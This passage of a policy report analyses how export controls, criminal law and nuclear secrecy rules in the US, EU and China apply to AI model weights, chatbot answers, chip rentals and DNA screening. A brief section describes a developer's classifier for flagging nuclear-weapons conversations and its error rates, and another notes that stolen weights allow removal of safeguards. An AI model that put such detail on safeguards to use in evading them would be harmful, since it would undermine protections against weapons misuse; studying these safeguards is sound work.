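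The word "necessary" keeps most scientific knowledge out of these definitions. On the US and EU lists, an entry for technology generally covers only the information that gives a listed item its controlled features. General advice on keeping a laboratory sterile does not meet that test, but a production method specific to a listed toxin may.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the US regulations, counts any "transmission out of the United States" as an export. Sharing technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States, whether in conversation, in writing or on a screen, also counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a California office, that counts as an export to China.

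Article 2 of the EU regulation covers sending software or technology electronically outside the EU, making it available electronically to people there, or describing technology to them over the telephone. It has no general deemed export rule, so a Chinese engineer in Paris can read the same code without this counting as an export. China's law is closer to the American approach because it applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals, and its wording does not limit where this happens.

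Model weights are hard to classify as either "software" or "technology". The US rule of January 2025 described AI models as software programs but listed their weights as technology. The rules on deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A foreign engineer who opens weights in California therefore receives an export if they are technology, but not if they are more like object code. BIS seems to have assumed that they are technology, because it exempted many foreign employees of American and allied companies from the rule. BIS has since removed the list entry for weights, so their classification is unsettled again, though this has little practical effect while most transfers of weights need no licence.

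US law also allows some storage abroad. Under Part 734, sending unclassified software or technology to a foreign server is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A developer could keep an encrypted backup of its model weights in Ireland on these terms. Running the model there for customers would normally require decrypting the weights, so the exemption might no longer apply.

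### Published information and basic research

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is putting it in an open library, presenting it at an open conference, or selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one.

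Open weights usually meet this test. BIS's 2025 licence rule for powerful models excluded any model whose developer had published its weights in this sense. It is less clear whether weights qualify if the developer approves each download or forbids users to pass them on, since either condition restricts dissemination. Many open-weight licences allow copying but ban certain uses, such as weapons work, and the regulation does not address whether such a ban counts as a restriction on dissemination.

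Closed weights fail the test because the developer keeps them secret. The exemption for fundamental research does not help much either, because it covers only research whose results are ordinarily published and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. Once a company decides to keep its results proprietary, they become subject to the EAR. A developer that voluntarily lets the US government review its work before publication does not lose the exemption, provided it publishes in line with the review.

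The US test for publication does not depend on how dangerous the information is. This makes some sense for textbooks, since there is little point in licensing one copy of something that anyone can read, but less for a new model, which nobody outside the company has before its release. The developer can take the weights outside export control by releasing them to everyone, including people it could not lawfully have sent them to privately.

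Congress or BIS could narrow the exemption, and BIS's rules already do so in two cases. They still control some published encryption software, as well as files for making certain firearms if someone has posted them online in a form ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. Model weights resemble the firearm files in that they also do something when a user loads them into a machine. But a rule against publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects encryption source code, which programmers can read. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning would protect model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

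The EU's list has similar exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for basic scientific research, but a Dutch case shows that a government may apply them differently. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could submit the work to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in 2012. A court in Haarlem upheld the requirement in 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim and that its methods were not yet public. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the work had needed a licence.

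In the Haarlem court's view, publication does not exempt information that is still secret when its author decides to publish, so researchers would need the licence first. This has little effect on ordinary open-weight models because Annex I has no entry for their weights, even after its 2025 update. It could affect a specialised biology model if its developer had trained it on unpublished methods for producing listed pathogens and an authority decided that the weights contained those methods.

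Neither China's Export Control Law nor the State Council's 2024 dual-use regulations contain a general exemption for published information, though individual measures sometimes exempt it. In October 2025, for example, the commerce ministry exempted public-domain technology and basic scientific research from its new controls on rare earth know-how. Chinese companies regularly publish the weights of their leading models, which suggests that the ministry does not think publication needs a dual-use licence, but this apparent tolerance gives developers less protection than a written exemption would.

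### When an export needs a licence

Most exports from the United States need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires one for listed items, depending on the destination and the reason for control, and its list includes technology for producing many pathogens and toxins. Unlisted items subject to the Export Administration Regulations can go to most countries without a licence.

The exceptions are the catch-all controls in part 744, which cover nuclear uses (section 744.2), missiles and drones (section 744.3), and chemical and biological weapons (section 744.4). An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if it knows that the item will be used for one of these purposes. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS may infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An AI company that ignored clear warnings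 about a customer would therefore find it harder to defend itself under these rules than under an accomplice law that required it to know of a particular crime.

Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applies to people's activities as well as to items. American citizens, residents and companies need a licence to support foreign weapons programmes, and support includes any service that they know may assist one. The exemption for published information removes an item from the EAR but does not clearly cover such services. An American engineer might still need a licence to help a foreign biological weapons laboratory adapt a model whose weights were free to download.

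Civil nuclear technology has its own export rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material, and the Department of Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The department's regulation, Part 810, also covers Americans' assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. It permits much of this technology and assistance for a list of approved countries and requires specific approval for others, including China. Publicly available information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. Sharing a model's unpublished advice on designing an enrichment plant could therefore require the department's permission, even if the plant is for a peaceful power programme.

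In the EU, a company needs authorisation to export anything listed in Annex I, which includes the Australia Group's chemical and biological items, as well as nuclear materials and technology (Category 0). Article 4 also covers unlisted items if the authorities have warned the exporter of a link to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the exporter is aware of one. The Australia Group's guidelines have the same catch-all, but only for chemical and biological weapons. Member states may also require exporters who only have grounds for suspicion to notify the authorities.

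Article 8 adds a similar rule for technical assistance, which includes advice, training and the transfer of skills by electronic means. The rule applies only to assistance related to items in Annex I, and it exempts information in the public domain. Article 4 has no such exemption, so a national authority worried about a particular open-weight model might try to use that article to stop its release. The authority would have to connect the model with a weapons purpose, which is difficult when anyone in the world can download it.

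China's system now looks much like the other two. On 1 December 2024, new regulations and a single control list replaced separate rules for dual-use nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items. Nuclear materials and reactors remain under a separate regulation. Under the catch-all in Article 12 of the Export Control Law, an exporter must apply for a licence for unlisted goods, technologies or services if it knows or should know that they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or if the authorities have told it so. The same rule covers risks to China's national security or interests, so the government can use it for purposes unrelated to nonproliferation.

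China's "should know" standard makes it easier to hold an exporter liable than the EU's "aware" standard does. China's Article 12 also covers services, which could include answering questions or renting out computing power. The EU's Article 4 covers only items, so a European authority would have to show that the customer received software or technology.

### American attempts to list AI itself

In October 2021, BIS took an early step towards controlling AI-related biology by listing software for certain DNA synthesis machines, as the Australia Group had agreed. The entry covers software that is designed for listed machines and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The EU's list follows the Australia Group and includes the same kind of software. Because the control depends on the link to a machine, it does not cover an AI model that designs a dangerous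 protein on a laptop, even though the design may be harder to obtain than the software that prints the DNA.

In January 2025 BIS required licences for advanced flow cytometers, which measure and sort individual cells, and for certain mass spectrometers, which identify proteins. BIS was concerned that developers could use the large amounts of high-quality biological data these instruments produce to train AI models and biological design tools. BIS issued a separate licence rule for model weights the same week, and the later withdrawal of that rule did not affect the instrument controls. Neither the EU's Annex I nor China's 2024 list has a general control on biological instruments based on this concern.

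BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the closed weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS chose computing power as a rough measure of a model's ability and accepted that better measures might appear. It argued that the weights of a powerful model could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and that anyone who had the weights could more easily remove the developer's safeguards. A company can close a customer's account, but it could not take back weights that a terrorist group had stolen.

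Under the rule, BIS planned to refuse most applications, but it made exceptions for companies that met security conditions and were based in the United States or one of 18 allied and partner countries. The rule would also have applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. If a company in Dubai had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to another country, or even to a new user within the UAE.

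BIS excluded open weights from the rule because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Independent researchers could use them to study safety, for example, and small companies could use them to build specialised products. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because there was little reason to steal their weights when better ones were free. As open models improved, the control would have applied to fewer closed ones.

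The rule also exempted access to models over the internet. BIS placed no new restrictions on apps or on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send questions to a model, because it wanted foreigners to benefit from the models without holding the weights. This was a sensible way to prevent theft, but the only safeguard against a customer asking a dangerous question was whatever filter the developer had installed.

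Companies never had to comply with the rule, because BIS announced in May 2025, days before the main deadline, that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations, and Part 734 still contained the provision on foreign-trained weights in August 2026. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the list entry for weights and most of the rest of the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The EU and Chinese dual-use lists had no equivalent entry.

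China has a separate catalogue, based on its foreign trade law, of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence under the catalogue to export certain speech and text technologies for interacting with AI, and systems that use data about users to recommend content to them. These restrictions protect Chinese industry and national security in general and have no specific connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much of a modern chatbot they cover.

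### Chips and remote training

The US government has been more persistent about chips. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, partly because of their use in designing weapons, and extended the controls the following year. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance from May 2026 confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever its data centre is. But BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

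In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) connected these chips to the older weapons law. It warned that the part 744 catch-alls may apply when a company supplies chips to a cloud provider knowing that the provider will train a model for a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The company must also know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covers Americans who support such training, even if they ship nothing. BIS added that it could place foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods, even if they had broken no rule.

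This stretches the catch-all a long way. A weapons laboratory that buys a fermenter can use it directly to grow an agent. A chip only trains a model, which may then help someone design a weapon months or years later. If the model is general-purpose, the supplier will rarely know about that last step. The statement is therefore most useful against openly military projects or customers with a known history of weapons work.

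Until recently, renting computing power was mostly outside the EAR. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took this view in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014. BIS also concluded that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia.

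The November 2026 rule addresses this with a new section, 744.24, which requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of combined chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed for ordinary training, those chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn rule on weights. The new rule therefore covers customers operating far below that scale.

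Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one large customer among several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre changes the use of chips it already has. Centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Section 744.24 rests on a broader concern about China's access to advanced computing and, unlike the policy statement, does not require any link to a weapon.

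Neither the EU's regulation nor China's has a comparable rule on remote access. The EU added certain advanced computing chips to Annex I in 2025, but that update controls exports of the chips themselves.

### Four transactions under three laws

The table assumes that the company has no warning of a weapons purpose and that no sanctions apply.

| Transaction | United States | European Union | China |
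|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Outside the EAR if anyone may download them and pass them on. **Unsettled:** weights with approval steps or restrictive licences | No licence for ordinary models, which Annex I does not list. **Unsettled:** first publication of a model that contains listed know-how | No entry for weights on the 2024 list. **Unsettled:** the law has no general exemption for publication, and the catalogue of restricted technologies may cover some AI functions |
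| Sending closed weights to a foreign affiliate | An export, but most destinations need no licence since BIS removed the entry for weights | An export if the affiliate is outside the EU, but ordinary models need no licence | An export. **Unsettled:** whether the catalogue of restricted technologies covers the model |
| Answering a foreign user's question | Use of the model alone is not an export. **Unsettled:** an answer that contains unpublished, controlled technology | Sending listed technology abroad is an export. **Unsettled:** whether a generated answer counts as public or basic research | The law covers technology and services. **Unsettled:** whether an ordinary answer counts as either |
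| Renting out chips for training | Chips in foreign data centres need a licence if customers based in China or similar countries get more than the threshold. **Unsettled:** data centres inside the United States | No licence for the rental itself. Exports of listed chips need one | No specific rule on rental |

Whether the EAR covers a chatbot's answer can depend on whether the information is already public. A pharmacologist in Brazil might ask an American chatbot how to produce botulinum toxin, which is on the US control list but also has medical uses. If the reply repeats a method from an open journal, the information is already public and the EAR does not apply. If the model works out a better method that nobody has published, the reply may be controlled technology, and sending it to Brazil may require a licence. The company can't tell which kind of reply the model gave without checking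 it against the literature.

The company could argue that its service is open to all, like a journal that anyone can subscribe to, but the comparison is weak because each reply goes to one person and the company blocks some questions and some users. It could also argue that the pharmacologist caused the export by asking the question. BIS's opinions on cloud computing do not settle this, because they dealt with customers who used software or computing power and received no controlled technology. BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules. Filters that refuse detailed questions about listed agents therefore reduce an American developer's risk of export penalties as well as the danger of an attack.

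It is unclear whether US controls on rented chips depend on where the data centre is. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports between foreign countries and in-country transfers, which Part 734 defines as transfers within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Texas, the chips stay in the United States, so the new section appears not to cover the data centre, although the ban on supporting weapons programmes does. That would be odd for a rule about remote access, but it matches BIS's stated concern with third countries.

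If the company learns that its customer is working on a weapon, most of these differences disappear. An American developer would need a licence before sending weights, answering another question or renting out a chip, and BIS would almost certainly refuse. A Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence under Article 12. A European developer would have to notify its national authority before sending software or technology. Renting out chips alone, however, might not be covered by Article 4 or Article 8, and would then be left to criminal law.

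## What does US AI guidance take from weapons law?

The US government's most detailed public advice on AI and chemical or biological weapons is a voluntary draft from January 2025. It draws on a research policy, one category of military export controls and the screening of DNA orders, but doesn't mention any weapons treaty or crime. Federal AI policy has since concentrated on hacking. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the developer's legal risk comes mostly from older laws. These include criminal statutes, under which liability depends on what the company knew or intended, and a law that makes certain nuclear information secret no matter who produces it.

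### NIST's draft guidelines

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is a set of guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute for companies that develop large general-purpose models. The institute was the AI testing unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. The guidelines recommend that developers identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what they have done. They concern marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what an attacker could already do with other tools.

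The term "dual-use" in the guidelines comes from export control, but the institute took its definition of a dual-use model from President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110. A model qualifies if it performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons. It qualifies even if the developer has added safeguards. Unlike a dual-use fermenter, a dual-use model needs no licence under these guidelines.

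The institute also warns developers against looking only at the model. An attack usually takes several steps, and a model may help with only some of them. Existing safeguards, such as controls on physical dual-use materials, "may be substantially more determinative of real-world risks". The guidelines therefore rely on weapons law indirectly, because developers should consider barriers to physical resources when they estimate risk. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are less dangerous if an attacker cannot buy the precursor. But the institute does not identify the relevant controls or explain how much protection they give, so each developer has to judge for itself whether the precursor is hard to buy.

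### References to weapons law in Appendix D

Appendix D applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse, and Appendix E applies them to hacking. No appendix covers nuclear misuse, although the main text lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the possible misuses.

In Appendix D, the institute advises developers to imagine particular attackers, such as an organised violent group, a lone scientist with a doctorate, or an amateur with few resources. Developers then ask which obstacles the model would remove for each one. They weigh how much harm the attack could do, how much the model adds to what the attacker could manage anyway, and how likely it is to overcome the obstacle. The appendix contains these references to law, official policy and related controls:

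| Reference | How the institute uses it |
|---|---|
| The 2024 US policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | As a model for assessing risk, as a possible limit on sharing test results, and as a description of agents that a model should not help design |
| "Export controls", with one example: Category XIV of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | As a possible limit on sharing test results |
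| "Treaties", without naming any | As one of several kinds of rules that laboratory studies must follow |
| Screening of DNA orders | As a defence to count when estimating risk, a practice that developers can help improve, and a safeguard that models should not help anyone evade |
| "International norms" | As something that may discourage an attacker |
| Law enforcement | As a source of expertise on threats, and as something that models should not help anyone evade |

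The appendix does not name the BWC, the CWC, the Australia Group or Resolution 1540. It also leaves out the Commerce Department's export rules, the federal rules on dangerous pathogens and every criminal statute. Several of these would have been useful at particular points:

- The institute distinguishes governments from non-state actors, as Resolution 1540 does, but does not mention the resolution or the treaty duties of governments.
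- It warns about help with acquiring or making dangerous agents without referring to any of the official lists of such agents and their precursors.
- On sharing test results, it cites the ITAR, the State Department's rules on military exports. Category XIV covers chemical and biological warfare agents. The Commerce Department's list, which the institute leaves out, covers much more of the know-how found in civilian laboratories.
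- The main text advises companies to work with law enforcement on misuse, but neither it nor the appendix explains when continuing to help a suspicious user could itself become a crime.

The first two omissions are easy to defend, because a guide to managing risk need not restate treaties that bind only governments, and a fixed list of agents would miss new ones. The other two matter more because they concern the developer's own liability. Testers may need a Commerce Department licence to email a colleague abroad an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin, but they would not learn this from the appendix.

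The appendix also lacks the general-purpose criterion, which depends on what someone intends to do with an agent. A developer rarely knows this, so the institute classifies a model's abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Planning experiments is "mixed dual-use", troubleshooting laboratory work is "high-impact dual-use", and helping to spread an agent is "predominantly harmful". Developers might check users' identities for the first group, check both identity and membership of a recognised institution for the second, and tightly restrict access to the third. This resembles export licensing, with the company checking who the customer is and whether the stated use makes sense. The main difference is that a company can ignore the advice without penalty.

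### Federal policy turns to hacking

Executive Order 14110 was stricter than NIST's guidelines. It required companies to report their safety tests to the government when training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence, not on any weapons statute.

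President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of its guidelines, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST invited comments until 15 March but appears never to have published a final version. It has since turned to how evaluators should test models. It took comments on one draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until the end of March 2026, and opened comments on another, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in November 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without one.

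The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Chemical and biological testing remained part of its work. Shortly before the name change, NIST had sought a contractor to develop such tests through *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in evaluating advanced models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks, together with agencies that have relevant expertise. The plan relied more on this testing and on screening DNA orders than on the weapons treaties.

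It is unclear how much of this testing continues. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, describes a small office with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. The office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political pressure could affect findings on subjects such as bioweapons, while others think access to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency,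 and that other leading developers had no such agreements.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

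A model that gave expert advice on nerve agents but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the scheme. This gap may matter little for general-purpose models, since those that are very good at hacking are often good at chemistry and biology too. Officials with early access could also test for those abilities. The gap is more serious for specialised biology models, which can design proteins without being able to write software.

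The White House also told prosecutors to prioritize certain crimes involving AI. The order names the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It includes other federal crimes only when someone uses AI to break into a computer or to commit the crime during a break-in. The priority would not cover a terrorist who asked a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe, though the ordinary weapons statutes would still apply.

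The Congressional Research Service compares covered models with the dual-use goods listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal export control group for conventional arms and related technology. The comparison fits the government's wish to see sensitive technology early, but Wassenaar goods need an export licence and covered models do not. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the scheme works, because officials completed the framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Trump also asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact, which again relied on them to regulate themselves.

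California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The act excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, just as US export rules exempt published information. This exclusion makes sense for a law about what models add to public knowledge, but a company may struggle to show that a tailored answer is "substantially similar" to information scattered across many sources.

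### Screening DNA orders

The clearest link between US AI policy and weapons control lists is a set of rules for buying synthetic DNA. Executive Order 14110 required the White House science office to write them, because someone who has designed a dangerous virus with AI would still need the physical DNA. The resulting 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that checked both the customer and the sequence.

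Suppliers were to check DNA orders for sequences that best matched an agent on one of two lists. The first contains the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories may hold only with federal registration. The second is the Commerce Department's export control list, whose biological entries largely follow those of the Australia Group, an informal export control group. The Australia Group thus influenced which sequences US suppliers would look for, even in domestic orders. From October 2026, the framework was also to cover other sequences known to make an organism harmful, even if they did not come from a listed agent.

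In May 2025, when suppliers still had little experience with the framework, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. He also ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on dangerous research, which NIST's Appendix D cites most often. Both deadlines passed that year without a new version of either document.

The AI Action Plan returned to DNA screening in July 2025. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on suppliers' assurances. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one company could not simply go to another. The Australia Group's "no undercut" policy serves a similar purpose among governments. But a condition on federal grants does not bind private buyers without one,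 and whether screening can recognise AI-designed sequences is a separate question.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Federal criminal law applies to companies as well as individuals, and Congress wrote much of it to carry out the weapons treaties. The main provisions are in Title 18 of the US Code:

| Provision | What the defendant must have done | What the defendant must have known or intended |
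|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a), biological weapons | Developed, made, acquired, transferred or possessed an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helped a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Acted knowingly, for a purpose that was not peaceful |
| Section 175(b), unjustified possession | Possessed an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified | Knew of the possession; no plan to attack is necessary |
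| Section 175b, listed pathogens and toxins | Possessed a listed agent without the required registration | Knew of the possession; no plan to attack is necessary |
| Section 229, chemical weapons | Developed, made, acquired, possessed or used a chemical weapon, or helped any person "in any way" to do so | Acted knowingly |
| Section 832(a), weapons programmes | Took part in or supported a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme of a designated terrorist group or state sponsor of terrorism | Took part wilfully or gave the support knowingly |
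| Section 842(p), weapons instructions | Taught someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributed information about it | Intended the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or knew that the recipient planned to use it for one |

Sections 175 and 229 follow the treaties closely, including the difference between the treaties' assistance clauses, so only section 229's clause covers help to a lone attacker. The gap in section 175 matters less than the same gap in the BWC, because the general federal accomplice statute also applies. Under that statute, a prosecutor must show that the helper meant to make the crime succeed.

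The Supreme Court read one of these statutes, section 229, narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). A Pennsylvania woman had spread toxic chemicals on her rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The chemicals seemed to meet the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, which section 229 repeats, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly intended the section to cover an ordinary local assault. A chatbot user who planned a small poisoning would probably face state charges instead.

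Section 175b instead depends on a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins. Under the select agent rules, laboratories must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before they hold any of these agents, and must accept inspections. Staff with access must pass an FBI security check. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not a genetic sequence on a computer. An AI model that describes how to make such a virus needs no registration, though a user who makes the virus may commit a crime.

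Relying on a list can also help a defendant. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration because section 175b referred to an outdated list. Congress corrected the law the following year.

Section 842(p) fits chatbots most closely because it covers information and does not require anyone to have built a weapon or tried to build one. It would cover much of what models produce, since it applies to information about making a weapon "in whole or in part". However, it requires proof of intent or knowledge. In January 2025, Las Vegas police reported that a man had asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel. To convict OpenAI under this section, a prosecutor would have to show that the company intended its answers to help someone commit such a crime or knew what the man was planning.

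Section 832 uses a broad definition of support that includes expert advice and other services. A company that knowingly let North Korean weapons scientists use its model could therefore face charges even if it shipped nothing. But the section's clause on weapons programmes covers only those of designated terrorist groups and state sponsors of terrorism. For other nuclear projects, prosecutors can use the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing or making an atomic weapon without government authority. Section 832 also bans developing or possessing a radiological weapon (the R in CBRN) without lawful authority.

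A Supreme Court case about social media suggests that prosecutors would struggle against a company that merely offers a model to the public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by the Islamic State sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group by hosting its content. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the companies had treated the group like any other user. An AI company could also argue that it treats all its customers alike. But Twitter carried other people's messages, whereas a chatbot writes new instructions for the person who asks. A court might therefore see the AI company as less passive than Twitter, though it would still have to decide what the company knew.

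US criminal courts, like BIS, can treat a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts as if it knew them. An AI company that switched off its misuse filter after repeated warnings about one customer would be in a weaker legal position than a company that never had a filter.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

US law treats nuclear weapons differently by controlling the information itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers describe this information as "born secret" because an official does not have to classify it first.

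The definition of Restricted Data also applies wherever the information comes from, so a private physicist's new nuclear bomb design is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Ordinary secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private chemist's new route to a nerve agent is not classified, however dangerous it is. On its face, the Restricted Data definition would also cover a bomb design that an AI model worked out from public textbooks.

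A private person does not automatically commit a crime by having such information. Under the section on disclosure, prosecutors must show that the person passed it on intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe it would do either. But the government can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons facilities. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, finding that parts of the article were probably Restricted Data and that it could help a country build such a bomb sooner. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter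 containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

No higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to keep privately developed information secret in this way. The question could arise again because a language model can combine facts from many public documents, much as Morland did. It is also unclear whether a model's weights could count as Restricted Data if the model can reliably produce a secret design. If they did, the company might have to protect its whole product as a nuclear secret.

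The rule makes it hard to test whether a model gives dangerous nuclear advice, because a tester has to ask about sensitive details and check the answers. Only people with the right clearance can reliably do this, and they could reveal secrets by telling the company which answers were correct. The company might also have to remove correct answers from its ordinary computers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute does not explain why its guidelines lack a nuclear appendix, but these difficulties are a plausible reason. Chemical and biological testing can involve secrets too, but much of the relevant science is unclassified.

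Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. From 2024, NNSA experts tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. They also gave the company an unclassified list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations. Labeling a conversation does not require determining whether a bomb design would work, so the company can run the classifier without holding nuclear weapons secrets.

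In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had labelled 96% of test conversations correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. However, the test used only a few hundred artificial conversations. Even if 300 of them had been harmless, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1%, or 10,000 mistakes in a million harmless conversations. When Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations, it did raise false alarms, including some on conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic added a second step that summarises related conversations together, which helped reviewers recognise that these were harmless.

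## What do EU AI rules take from weapons law?

The European Union legally requires much of what the United States recommends in voluntary guidance. Since August 2025, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the risk that a model helps someone carry out a CBRN attack. A Code of Practice explains how companies can meet this duty. Neither text cites a weapons treaty, the Australia Group or the EU's own export control regulation. The EU took the CBRN category from earlier international statements about AI, and companies have to look elsewhere for definitions of its terms.

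### From a recital to a legal duty

The AI Act names CBRN risks only in a recital, one of 180 introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but create no duties. Recital 110 says that general-purpose models could pose "systemic risks", such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It adds that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to CBRN risks, including the ways a model might lower "barriers to entry" to developing, acquiring or using weapons.

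The recital does not name these international approaches, but its wording closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. The G7 code resembles promises that American companies made to the White House that July. It mentions non-state actors, the subject of Resolution 1540. The EU dropped those words, so the recital has even less connection with weapons law than the G7 code does.

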